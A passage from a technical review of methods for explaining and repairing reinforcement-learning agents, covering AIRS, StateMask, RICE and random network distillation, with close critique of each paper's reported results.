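The published fidelity results don't show how serious the problem is. Yu and colleagues tested AIRS on episodes played by the same agent that had produced the training recordings, so the states were probably similar. They don't report a more demanding test, in which they would push the agent off its usual path, score the states it reached, and then randomise its actions there to see whether the scores were right.

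This weakness matters less when choosing where to restart training, because AIRS only has to score states the agent has already visited. It can't propose a useful state that the agent has never reached, but neither can other methods that choose from the agent's own trajectories. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in the RICE paper that step-level explanations don't help when an agent has seen very few of the states that a good policy would visit. When they used AIRS's scores inside RICE on four simulated-robot tasks, the results were slightly better than with randomly chosen states and slightly worse than with RICE's own scores.

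Once a repair has changed the agent's behaviour, AIRS needs new recordings and a new explanation model, as EDGE does. Each model took 13 minutes or less in Yu and colleagues' experiments, so repeated rounds of recording, scoring and retraining would be practical, but they tried only one round. In StateMask, published later the same year, Cheng and colleagues dropped the recordings and trained the explanation while the agent played, using random actions to take the agent off its usual path.

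## StateMask: finding critical states by randomising actions, then retraining from them

StateMask tests a state's importance by replacing the agent's action there with a random one. If the final reward doesn't change, the agent's own action didn't matter. Testing every step of every episode this way takes far too long, as the exhaustive search in the AIRS experiments showed. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second neural network, the mask network, to identify the states where random actions do no harm. The critical states are those where the mask network keeps the agent's own action.

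To use StateMask, a developer needs to see the states the agent sees and query its policy for actions, but doesn't need the policy's weights or value estimates. The developer also needs a working environment, usually a simulator, because the mask network learns while the agent plays.

### What the mask network learns

At each step, the agent draws an action a from its policy, and the mask network receives the same state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent takes a. If it outputs 1, the agent takes a random action other than a. The agent's policy stays fixed, so it can be treated as part of the environment, and training the mask network is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with two possible actions in every state.

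Let m(s) be the probability that the network outputs 1 in state s. The agent and the mask together follow the policy

π_m(a|s) = (1 − m(s)) π(a|s) + m(s) u(a|s),

where u picks the random action. The importance of a state is 1 − m(s), the probability that the network keeps the agent's action. Training tries to

minimise |η(π) − η(π_m)|

while randomising as many actions as possible.

In a simple example, an agent can go left or right at each of three steps, and it earns a reward of 1 only for going right at step 2. The trained agent always goes right, so η(π) = 1 if we ignore discounting. With only two actions, the random replacement for "right" is always "left".

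| Steps randomised | Masked return | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |

A mask that never intervenes closes the gap as well as one that randomises steps 1 and 3, but it does not show which steps matter. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a sparsity term, w times the average of m(s), which rewards the network for randomising. With w = 0.3, each randomised step adds a bonus of 0.1. Randomising step 1 or step 3 loses no reward, so the network should do it, whereas randomising step 2 would lose a reward of 1. The importance scores for the three steps are therefore 0, 1 and 0. w has to be small, because above 3 the bonus for randomising step 2 would exceed the lost reward.

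Cheng and colleagues set w between 0.00001 and 0.001 in five of their ten games and to zero in the other five, which include both robot games and StarCraft II. When w is zero, the objective does not favour a harmless random action over the agent's own. The network presumably still randomised some actions in those games because an untrained network outputs 1 about half the time, and training lowers that probability only where random actions hurt performance. The choice of w made little difference to fidelity in tests on Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass.

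The mask network evaluates steps together, so it can identify important steps that individual tests would miss. Suppose an agent passes two keys and needs one of them to open a door. Randomising its action at only one key does no harm, so testing each step alone would mark both as unimportant. Randomising both would leave the agent without a key, so the mask network has to keep at least one of the two actions. However, which one it keeps is arbitrary, so two equally useful steps could get very different scores.

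### Keeping the return from overshooting

The absolute value makes the objective awkward to optimise, because the masked return needs to rise if it is below the target and fall if it is above. An obvious approach is to check which case applies before each update and adjust the return accordingly.

Suppose η(π) = 1 and the masked return is 0.8. An update might raise the masked return too far, to 1.3, which is possible because random actions sometimes beat a flawed agent's. The next update might then lower it to 0.6. The gap between the two returns would have grown from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.4, and training could keep oscillating like this.

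Cheng and colleagues prevent this by requiring the new masked return to be at least as high as the old one and no higher than 2η(π) minus the old one. In the example, the upper limit is 2 × 1 − 0.8 = 1.2. Every value from 0.8 to 1.2 is within 0.2 of the target, so the gap can't grow. The constraint allows an update to 1.1, which halves the gap, but not an update to 1.3.

The new return is unknown until games are played with the new mask, so the method estimates it from games played with the old mask, using a result from trust region policy optimisation, the predecessor of PPO. The estimate L is the old masked return plus the expected advantage of the new mask's decisions in the states that the old mask visited. The true return differs from L by at most C·KL, where C is a constant and KL is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new decisions in any state. If L is 1.05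 and this margin is 0.1, the true return lies between 0.95 and 1.15, inside the limits. If L is 1.15, the true return could be as high as 1.25, and the update might widen the gap.

Two things weaken this guarantee in practice. The theoretical margin would allow only tiny updates, so Cheng and colleagues replace it with a limit on the average divergence and then with PPO's clipping, standard shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that the masked return starts below the target. If it starts at 1.1, the upper limit becomes 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, which is below the lower limit of 1.1. The same algebra gives the right range for this case, from 0.9 to 1.1, but the training procedure has to detect the case and lower the return.

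It does so with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a number that rises when an update breaks the upper limit. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Run the unmasked agent for 500 games to estimate η(π), and set λ to 0.
2. Play a batch of steps with the current mask, and estimate the advantage of each decision to keep or randomise an action.
3. Update the mask network with PPO's objective, multiplied by the sign of 1 − λ, plus the sparsity term. If λ is below 1, the update raises the masked return. If λ is above 1, it lowers it.
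4. Update λ by comparing L with 2η(π) − η(π_old) − δ, where π_old is the agent under the old mask and δ is a small safety margin. If L is higher, λ rises. If L is lower, λ falls, but never below zero.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With η(π) = 1, an old return of 0.8 and δ = 0.01, the limit in step 4 is 1.19. An estimate of 1.1 leaves λ at zero, while an estimate of 1.3 exceeds the limit by 0.11 and raises λ in proportion. It may take several such violations for λ to pass 1 and reverse the direction of training, so a single noisy batch is less likely to do so.

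Like the naive procedure, this one alternates between raising and lowering the return, but with a delay and smaller steps. In all ten games, the gap shrank steadily until training converged. But Cheng and colleagues don't show the naive method's training curves, so it isn't clear how much of this stability comes from the multiplier and how much from PPO's clipping.

Cheng and colleagues also adjust the final reward in turn-based games. The game may end on the opponent's move, leaving the agent's last recorded step without a reward, so they set that step's reward to the result of the game.

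### How well the masked agent preserves its return

To check the masks, Cheng and colleagues played 500 games with and without each one and compared the average discounted returns. They used the games already described, the balancing tasks CartPole and Pendulum, and the board games Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe and Breakthrough (in which players race their pieces to the opponent's home row).

| Game | Agent's return | Relative error |
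|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% |
| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −0.13 | 2.58% |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78% |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | 11.02% |
| DouDizhu | 0.40 | 14.98% |

The mean error is low, at 5.17 per cent, but a mask that randomised nothing would have zero error, so the errors are hard to interpret without knowing what share of actions each mask randomised. Cheng and colleagues plot that share for only two games, Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass.

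Discounting also hides mistakes late in a long episode. An agent that balances the CartPole pole for the full 500 steps has a discounted return of 99.34 when γ is 0.99. If the mask's random actions made the pole fall at step 400, the return would still be 98.2, an error of about 1 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the effects of different states can cancel out, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion but leave to future work. Suppose an agent plays one state well, so that a random action there lowers its return by 0.3, and another badly, so that a random action there raises its return by 0.3. If the mask randomises both, the return stays the same, and the sparsity term favours this mask over one that randomises neither. The network would then label both states unimportant, including the one with the mistake that a developer most wants to find.

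They describe this cancellation within a single episode, but it can also happen between episodes, because η is an average over all of them. A mask that turned one win into a loss and one loss into a win over twenty games would leave the average unchanged.

### EDGE and two methods based on value estimates

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and with two methods that rely on the agent's own value estimates. Value-max, the simpler of these two, uses V(s) as the importance of a state. This is an odd measure, because a state can have a high value when the agent is certain to win whatever it does.

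In the earlier Pong example, the state in which the ball is about to reach the paddle has a value of 0.6. If the agent also wins 60 per cent of the time from a state where the ball is flying away, Value-max wrongly treats the two states as equally important.

The works that Cheng and colleagues cite for Value-max don't measure importance in this way. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical state as one where

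max_a Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, a) over all actions)

exceeds a threshold. In the example, moving up wins 80 per cent of the time and moving down never does, so this difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 when the ball is at the paddle. When the ball is flying away and every action has the same value, it is zero. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, a method for summarising an agent's behaviour to people, also compare the values of alternative actions. Value-max is therefore a weaker opponent than the methods it is supposed to represent.

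The other baseline, LazyMDP, is much closer to Huang and colleagues' definition. In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) give an agent an extra "lazy" action that hands control to a default policy, such as one that acts at random. The agent receives a fixed penalty whenever it takes control. The best strategy is to take control only when the *lazy-gap*, the difference between the value of the best action and the average value under the default policy, is greater than the penalty. With a random default and a penalty of 0.1, the Pong agent would take control when the ball is at the paddle, where the gap is 0.4, and choose the lazy action when the ball is flying away.

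Lazy agents and StateMask both mix purposeful and random actions. Jacq and colleagues train a new policy that acts only where it needs to. On Atari games, these lazy agents came close to DQN, a standard algorithm, and sometimes beat it. StateMask instead finds where an existing policy matters, without changing that policy. For their comparison, Cheng and colleagues used the lazy-gap to rank the target agent's states rather than training lazy agents. In several games, they first had to estimate the action-values because the agent didn't supply them.

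Ranking states by the agent's own estimates can miss states that need repair, because an agent that overrates a bad action may not rate the state as critical. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people the states the agent rates as critical, so that a user who notices that red lights are missing from a car's list knows not to trust the car. Automated repair has no user to notice such gaps. StateMask avoids the problem by learning which states are critical from the rewards that follow random actions.

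Cheng and colleagues report that StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten games, whether they considered the top 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of steps. They show these scores as charts, but give figures for a similar test in which they forced random actions at the 10 per cent of steps each method ranked highest. The table gives the resulting change in the agent's win rate in percentage points.

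| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.04 | −0.40 | −36.17 | −84.90 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.64 | −14.80 | −28.87 | −35.93 |
| Connect 4 | −33.33 | −26.30 | −22.57 | −35.37 |
| DouDizhu | −0.25 | −18.60 | −25.20 | −29.94 |
| StarCraft II | −70.00 | −77.33 | −72.00 | −83.00 |

StateMask's lead is large in Pong, where Value-max chose steps that hardly mattered. In Connect 4 and StarCraft II, its lead over the next-best method is smaller than the variation between runs. StateMask's lead also tends to shrink when the attack covers more steps. When the attack covered 30 per cent of steps, all four methods cut the StarCraft II agent's win rate by 97 points, and Value-max was slightly ahead of StateMask in Kick-And-Defend (74.30 against 74.10).

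These tests favour StateMask by design, because they measure how much the return changes when actions become random, which is what the mask network is trained to predict. High scores therefore mainly show that the training worked.

To get the better scores, StateMask also has to train a mask network, which took 20 million steps in each robot game and 80 million in StarCraft II, but only 20,000 in Pong. After training, explaining an episode took about as long as with Value-max and much less time than with LazyMDP in the four games where Cheng and colleagues measured it.

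### Finding the mistake in a lost game

In theory, StateMask has one clear advantage over EDGE for repairing a policy. In a lost round of Pong, EDGE can give its highest scores to steps where it is already too late to reach the ball. A random action at those steps changes nothing, so StateMask should score them low and select an earlier step, where the agent could still have saved the round.

In one game of Connect 4, an agent that Cheng and colleagues had trained only halfway lost after dropping its second-to-last piece into the seventh column. Playing the second column instead would have given it a chance to win, but by its final move it could no longer change the result. StateMask ranked the second-to-last move highest. The researchers picked this single game to illustrate the method, but it shows what a repair requires, which is finding a move where a different choice could have changed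 the result.

The absolute value in StateMask's objective matters because it penalises a masked return that is higher than the original as well as one that is lower. Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler version, PPOMask, which maximises the masked return instead. When the agent is about to blunder, a random move may be better, so PPOMask's objective favours randomising the action, which marks the state as unimportant. Under StateMask's objective, it is better to leave the blunder in place, because correcting it would move the return away from the original.

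Cheng and colleagues compared PPOMask and StateMask on four weaker agents. In Breakthrough, the masked return differed from the original by 28.57 per cent with PPOMask and 12.89 per cent with StateMask. In the other three games, the difference was 3.86 to 7.53 per cent with PPOMask and 2.57 to 5.34 per cent with StateMask. PPOMask also had lower fidelity. Even so, they later adopted a version of PPOMask's simpler objective in RICE, assuming that random actions are never better on average than the agent's own.

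To test whether people found the explanations convincing, Cheng and colleagues showed 41 participants videos of Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps highlighted by each of the four methods. For a near-optimal agent, 71 per cent thought StateMask's choices best matched their intuition, but only 59 per cent did for a weaker agent, the kind that needs repair. The survey measured preference, not whether participants could find the agent's mistakes.

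### Retraining from the critical stretch

The repair itself is simple:

1. Record a set of episodes and score their steps.
2. In each episode, find the most critical unbroken stretch of steps.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that stretch.
4. Let the agent play from there to the end of the game, and use the results to continue training its policy.

This repair changes the agent's network instead of using a look-up table as EDGE does, so what the agent learns in one state can influence its behaviour in similar states. PPO also estimates an advantage for each action, which can show which of several actions helped.

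Cheng and colleagues repaired the agents in seven of the ten games, leaving out three in which the agents were already nearly optimal. They used the same retraining procedure with each explanation method. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, for the four games in their main comparison, with the standard deviation over three repetitions in brackets.

| Explanation | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Connect 4 | DouDizhu |
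|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMask | +1.87 (0.12) | +2.42 (0.18) | +2.40 (0.20) | +0.47 (0.12) |
| LazyMDP | +1.47 (0.12) | +0.12 (0.12) | +1.33 (0.12) | +0.20 (0.00) |
| Value-max | +0.53 (0.12) | +1.07 (0.12) | +1.47 (0.12) | +0.13 (0.12) |
| EDGE | +1.13 (0.12) | +0.07 (0.12) | +2.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

StateMask comes first in every game, but the improvements are very small. In 500 games, its repaired agents won about 9 more in Pong, 12 more each in You-Shall-Not-Pass and Connect 4, and 2 more in DouDizhu. It beat the next-best explanation by only 2 games in 500 in both Pong and Connect 4.

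The gains were small partly because some agents had little room to improve. The Pong agent already won about 90.6 per cent of its rounds, so even a gain of 1.87 percentage points removed roughly a fifth of its losses.

The standard deviations look too small, however. A mean of 1.87 and a standard deviation of 0.12 fit gains of 9, 9 and 10 games in the three repetitions. If an agent wins 90 per cent of its games, its wins in separate sets of 500 would typically vary by six or seven by chance alone. The repetitions probably shared starting positions or random seeds. This could make the comparison before and after the repair more precise for those games, but we could then infer little from the reported deviations about how the agent would do in new ones.

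The remaining three games follow the same pattern. StateMask gained 1.37 points in Kick-And-Defend, compared with 1.03 for EDGE, and 2.47 in Tic-Tac-Toe, where no other method gained more than 0.23. In Pendulum, which has no winner, the average reward rose by 4.30 with StateMask and 2.65 with LazyMDP.

### Retraining or a look-up table?

In the supplement, Cheng and colleagues apply EDGE's look-up table to the two robot games with all four explanation methods. Comparing these results with those from their own retraining shows the effect of changing the repair but not the explanation. The figures are again percentage-point changes in win rate.

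| Explanation | Kick-And-Defend, table | Kick-And-Defend, retraining | You-Shall-Not-Pass, table | You-Shall-Not-Pass, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | 0.00 | +1.03 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Value-max | 0.00 | +0.70 | +0.75 | +1.07 |
| LazyMDP | 0.00 | +0.97 | +0.25 | +0.12 |
| StateMask | 0.00 | +1.37 | +0.25 | +2.42 |

Retraining did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and even the best explanation led to little improvement when used with the table. This supports Cheng and colleagues' view that the table was a bottleneck.

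But when Guo and colleagues used the table in these two games, with ten attempts, they gained 1.21 and 2.91 points, close to the 1.37 and 2.42 that StateMask gained by retraining. The exact agents or opponents may have differed. Retraining is clearly better than the table as Cheng and colleagues ran it, but it is uncertain whether it is better than the table at its best, at least in these two games.

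### Larger gains for weaker agents

Cheng and colleagues also repaired agents that were far from optimal. They used policies from halfway through training for Pong, Connect 4 and Breakthrough, and the weakest of three available kickers for Kick-And-Defend. The changes in win rate, again in percentage points, were much larger.

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
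| Pong | +5.80 | +5.40 | +12.00 | +13.60 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +7.42 | +8.43 | +4.78 | +10.26 |
| Connect 4 | +24.80 | +35.80 | +36.20 | +37.60 |
| Breakthrough | +68.40 | +65.80 | +68.80 | +69.00 |

An agent taken from halfway through training should improve if its training continues, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about the explanations. The differences between methods are more informative. In Pong, StateMask and LazyMDP gained more than twice as much as the other two methods, so the choice of explanation mattered a great deal. It hardly mattered in Breakthrough, where all four methods gained between 65.8 and 69.0 points and the results for a single method varied by about 3 points between repetitions. Nearly all of the improvement in Breakthrough must have come from something the four repairs had in common, most likely the extra training.

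Cheng and colleagues didn't compare StateMask with retraining from randomly chosen states or with continuing ordinary training for the same number of steps, and they don't report how long they retrained each agent. The experiments therefore show that StateMask's states are usually somewhat better starting points than those of the other three methods, but not that an agent needs an explanation to improve.

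Retraining only from critical states can also cause overfitting and leave some agents worse than before, as Cheng and colleagues found in RICE.

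## RICE: mixed starting states and added exploration

According to Cheng and colleagues, fine-tuning from critical states alone has two problems. The agent can overfit to those states and so play better from the middle of an episode than from the beginning. It can also stay stuck in the local optimum where its original training ended, because a new starting point doesn't by itself make it try unfamiliar behaviour. RICE mixes critical states with ordinary starting states to prevent overfitting, and rewards the agent for reaching novel states to get it out of the local optimum. The developer doesn't need to know which algorithm trained the agent, but does need a simulator.

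### A simpler way to train the mask network

RICE finds critical states with a mask network, as StateMask does, but trains it with a version of PPOMask's simpler objective. Cheng and colleagues assume that, in every state, random actions are on average no better than the agent's own. The masked return then can't exceed the original return, so the mask network only has to maximise the masked return, without a Lagrange multiplier.

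Each randomised step also earns a bonus α, which does the job of StateMask's sparsity term. The reward for training the mask becomes

R′(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + α m_t,

where m_t is 1 if the network randomises the action and 0 if it keeps it. Ordinary PPO can maximise this total. Take the earlier agent that has to go right at the second of three steps. With α = 0.1, a mask that randomises the other two steps collects 1.2, compared with 1 for a mask that does nothing. If random actions go left or right with equal probability, a mask that randomises all three steps collects 0.8 on average.

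Cheng and colleagues report fidelity scores similar to StateMask's in all their tasks, with training time 16.8 per cent shorter on average. The reduction ranged from 12 per cent in selfish mining to 19 per cent in driving, where training took about 25 hours instead of 30. AIRS was still far faster in its own driving experiment, although the two set-ups may have differed.

The paper's appendix gives conflicting values for α, 0.01 for every task in the text and 0.0001 in the accompanying table. The choice made little difference to fidelity, but it changes what the network should learn. A fully trained network randomises an action only if the expected loss is smaller than α. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, earns about 2 points per step, so with α = 0.0001 almost any random action would lose more reward than the bonus adds. The network should then keep nearly every action, and the ranking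 of states would depend on small differences left over from incomplete training.

### Choosing where an episode starts

With the mask network trained, refinement repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If it is below p, run the original agent for a fresh episode, score the states with the mask network, and reset the simulator to the state with the highest score. Otherwise, start the episode normally.
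3. Let the agent play from there, adding a novelty bonus to each reward.
4. Update the agent's policy with PPO, and update the network that calculates the bonus.

If ρ is the normal initial state distribution and d the distribution of critical states, episodes now begin according to

μ(s) = p d(s) + (1 − p) ρ(s).

With p = 0.25, about 250 of every 1,000 training episodes start from a critical state, though the number usually varies by chance between 220 and 280. The rest start normally. At p = 0, the method is continued PPO training with a novelty bonus, and at p = 1 it is close to StateMask's fine-tuning with the same bonus added.

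Critical starts can supply a smaller share of training steps than of episodes. Suppose a full episode lasts 1,000 steps, the critical state always comes at step 600, and the simulator keeps the original time limit. The 250 critical starts then supply 100,000 steps and the 750 normal starts supply 750,000, so less than an eighth of the training steps follow a critical start. The original agent also has to play 250 complete episodes to find the critical states, which takes another 250,000 steps. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether their comparisons with other methods count these steps.

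The procedure keeps selecting starting states from the original agent's trajectories. This suits the mask network, which learned from that agent, but the selected states may become less useful as the agent improves. For example, if the agent learns to handle a dangerous junction early in refinement, a quarter of its episodes may still begin there.

Resetting is easy in a simulator that can restore a saved state, but a physical robot may not reach the same state even if it repeats the same actions. Cheng and colleagues suggest training an agent to reach the critical state through a series of intermediate goals, but their experiments all use simulators.

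### Rewarding novel states

One way to encourage exploration is to count visits to each state and give the agent a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. If the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit, it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This doesn't work for a robot whose state consists of continuous positions and speeds, because the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every state would earn the full bonus.

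Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a prediction error. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The *target* network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each state into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The *predictor* network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers for the states the agent visits. The bonus for a state is the squared error,

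‖f(s) − f̂(s)‖².

Suppose the target network produces (0.3, −0.8) for some state and the predictor produces (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. After many visits to similar states, the predictor might produce (0.3, −0.7), which would lower the bonus to 0.01. The bonus can fall even if the agent never revisits the exact state, because training on one state also improves the predictions for similar states.

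Burda and colleagues illustrated this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and then tested it on new images of that digit. Its error was smaller when the training set had more examples of that digit.

Some earlier bonuses rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next, so it could keep earning them by watching television static, which it would never learn to predict. RND also avoids this problem, because its target network always gives the same output for the same state, which the predictor can in principle learn. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, an agent with the RND bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Previous methods without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half.

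The bonus isn't always reliable. A predictor that learned to copy the target network everywhere would give no bonus even in states the agent had never visited. Burda and colleagues concluded from the digit experiment that standard training doesn't generalise that far. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) finds that it can when the target network's outputs lack the kinds of variation that the predictor would get wrong in unfamiliar states, and proposes a target network with adjustable variation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses a different weakness, inconsistent bonuses, by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution.

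RND is still used. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to the internal activations of language models during training on mathematics problems and finds it especially effective among novelty bonuses. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) considers it a strong method but warns that seemingly small design choices can substantially affect the results.

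RICE adds the bonus to the ordinary reward:

R′(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + λ ‖f(s_{t+1}) − f̂(s_{t+1})‖².

The bonus depends on the state the action leads to, and λ controls its size. Cheng and colleagues normalise the bonus because raw prediction errors vary greatly between tasks and during training. They expect it to fade as the agent visits more states, leaving a policy that optimises the original reward.

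With the usual λ of 0.01, the bonus is small. Even a normalised bonus of 1 at every step would add only 10 points to a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode that scores about 2,000. The bonus could decide between two almost equally good actions, but it couldn't make up for a serious loss of speed. It should have more influence in tasks where most steps earn little or no reward.

### Comparing refinement methods with the same explanation

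Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on eight tasks. Four are simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the Reacher arm. The other four are selfish mining, malware editing, network defence, and driving in MetaDrive, where the car has to cross a stream of traffic. For network defence, they started from the winning entry in a public competition, CAGE Challenge 2.

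The table compares RICE with three other ways of refining the same agents. It gives each agent's score before refinement and the change each method made to that score. The first column after "Before" is for PPO with a lower learning rate. The next is for Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (JSRL), which uses the old policy to guide a new one. "StateMask" means fine-tuning only from critical states. StateMask and RICE both used critical states from RICE's mask network, so differences between their results come from the refinement and not from the explanation. The malware scores are success rates in per cent and the others are rewards, so a positive change is always an improvement. The brackets give the standard deviation of the score, not of the change.

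| Task | Before | PPO | JSRL | StateMask | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559.44 (19.15) | +79.31 (16.67) | +75.64 (9.82) | +92.62 (8.63) | +104.47 (20.98) |
| Walker2d | 3768.79 (18.68) | +196.84 (9.46) | +194.78 (6.73) | +198.17 (3.39) | +214.00 (3.15) |
| Reacher | −5.79 (0.73) | +2.75 (0.04) | +2.56 (0.26) | +2.34 (0.32) | +3.13 (0.03) |
| HalfCheetah | 2024.09 (28.34) | +109.22 (4.11) | +103.95 (0.91) | +61.19 (1.92) | +114.80 (3.22) |
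| Selfish mining | 14.36 (0.24) | +0.57 (0.45) | +0.52 (0.51) | +0.17 (0.33) | +2.20 (0.63) |
| Network defence | −23.64 (0.27) | +0.06 (0.37) | +0.67 (0.57) | −3.34 (0.84) | +3.62 (0.32) |
| Driving | 10.30 (2.25) | +3.07 (3.10) | +0.96 (3.66) | −2.68 (1.77) | +6.73 (1.65) |
| Malware | 42.20 (6.86) | +7.13 (8.59) | +0.90 (7.24) | +7.93 (8.14) | +15.33 (8.71) |

RICE has the highest average in every task, but on the robot tasks continued PPO training achieved most of RICE's gain: 76 per cent on Hopper, 88 on Reacher, 92 on Walker2d and 95 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, RICE also leads StateMask's fine-tuning by less than its own standard deviation.

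In the other four tasks, continued PPO achieved less than half of RICE's gain, and almost none of it in network defence. The network defence result is RICE's most impressive, because the agent had already won a competition and RICE still improved it by 3.62 points, about ten times the standard deviation. The malware result is less certain, because RICE's 7.4-point lead over the next-best method is smaller than the standard deviations, which are above 8.

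StateMask's fine-tuning made two agents worse. The driving agent's score fell from 10.30 to 7.62 and the network defender's from −23.64 to −26.98. The driving agent's fall is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, but the network defender's is several times larger and hard to explain by chance. In Reacher, HalfCheetah and selfish mining, StateMask's fine-tuning improved the agent, but less than continued PPO did. So in five of the eight tasks, a developer would have done better to ignore the critical states and keep training from the normal start. The StateMask experiments did not include this comparison with continued training.

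Cheng and colleagues chose RICE's p and λ separately for each task but don't report a similar search for the other methods, some of which might have improved with more tuning.

The RICE paper also compares RICE with self-imitation learning, which trains an agent to repeat its own past successes and so can't teach it an action it has never tried. RICE did better on all four robots, although self-imitation came fairly close on Reacher, scoring −2.87 to RICE's −2.66.

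In one driving example, the original agent moved into another car's lane and later hit that car. The mask network gave the lane change a high score, so the explanation identified a moment well before the collision, when the agent could still avoid it. After refinement with RICE, the agent took a different route and reached its destination.

### What each change contributes

RICE differs from StateMask's fine-tuning in both its starting states and its novelty bonus, so the main comparison can't show which of them matters. Cheng and colleagues separated their effects in a case study on the malware detector. They trained an agent for 100 epochs until it stopped improving, refined it in several ways, and tested each version in 500 runs.

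| Refinement | Success rate from the normal start |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8% |
| Continued PPO training | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | 36.2% |
| Mixed starting states | 58.4% |
| Mixed starting states and exploration | 68.2% |

The agent trained only from critical states succeeded in 50.8 per cent of test runs that began from critical states, but in 36.2 per cent of those that began from the normal start. Cheng and colleagues see this drop as evidence of overfitting. That is plausible, but the critical states might be easier places to start. To rule that out, they would need to report how often the original agent succeeded from the same states.

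The benefit of mixing doesn't depend on this interpretation. Both success rates were measured from the normal start, and adding normal starts to the training raised the rate by 22.2 percentage points. With 500 tests, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the increase is too large to be explained by chance variation in the tests. That variation could easily explain the 2.6-point gap between continued training and training from critical states only.

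Exploration added another 9.8 points. This is also more than we would expect from chance in the tests, but training results vary too. In the main comparison, the full method averaged 57.53 per cent on the same task with a standard deviation of 8.71, so the exploration gain in the case study is about one standard deviation. The case study's overall improvement was also unusually large, at 34.4 points compared with an average of 15.3. The case study is stronger evidence for mixed starts than for exploration.

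The task also had a faulty reward function, which Cheng and colleagues discovered partly because the mask network gave very different scores to steps with similar rewards. Most intermediate rewards were close to zero, which may be why a small novelty bonus had a visible effect. When they corrected the reward and trained a new agent, it succeeded in 72.0 per cent of tests, compared with 42.2 per cent under the old reward. RICE had reached 57.5 per cent with the faulty reward, so correcting the reward helped more than refining the agent.

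### Why training from critical states can damage earlier play

The likely mechanism is forgetting. A policy network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that improves one decision can change others. If every episode begins halfway through, the agent no longer practises the first half and isn't penalised for mistakes there, but it still has to play that half in the final tests.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, documented this kind of loss in the opposite direction. Their agents began fine-tuning at the start of a task and forgot how to handle later stages that they rarely reached. In one experiment, a robot arm that could already move objects had to learn to open a drawer first, and it forgot how to move objects before it had learned to open the drawer.

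The remedy was to penalize the new policy for moving too far from the old one. One version applies the penalty in states stored from the original training, and another in states the agent is currently visiting. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent scored about 5,000 points before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score, while adding the current-state penalty helped it reach more than 10,000.

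RICE starts some training episodes from the normal initial states, which protects the agent's early play by keeping it in the training data. Unlike a penalty for departing from the old policy, these starts leave the agent free to correct early mistakes. But they only protect its behavior in states it still reaches, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether combining them with a penalty would work better.

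Evidence from other researchers also supports mixed starts. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with a PPO agent that has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Some episodes began normally, while others began after the agent had picked up the key, unlocked the door or passed through it. This mixture produced higher success and return from the normal start in 11 of 12 comparisons with continued training from the same checkpoint on the same budget. The researchers chose the later stages from their knowledge of the task, so the experiments did not test mask networks.

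A second intervention in the same study gave the agent more varied practice at the door. Its choices there improved in all 12 comparisons, but its success from the normal start improved in only seven. Better decisions at an important point didn't always help the agent complete the whole task, much as in RICE's malware case study.

*Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) also recommends starting more episodes near important states, but it takes those states from an expert's demonstrations, so they lie on a path to success. RICE has no expert and can only choose among states that the agent it is repairing has reached.

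### How much p and λ matter

Cheng and colleagues tried p at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in every task. Performance was low at 0 and 1 and generally best at 0.25 or 0.5. It was low at 0 even in runs with a novelty bonus, so exploration from the normal start didn't produce the full improvement. In the main experiments, they used 0.25 for Hopper, Walker2d, selfish mining and driving, and 0.5 for the other tasks.

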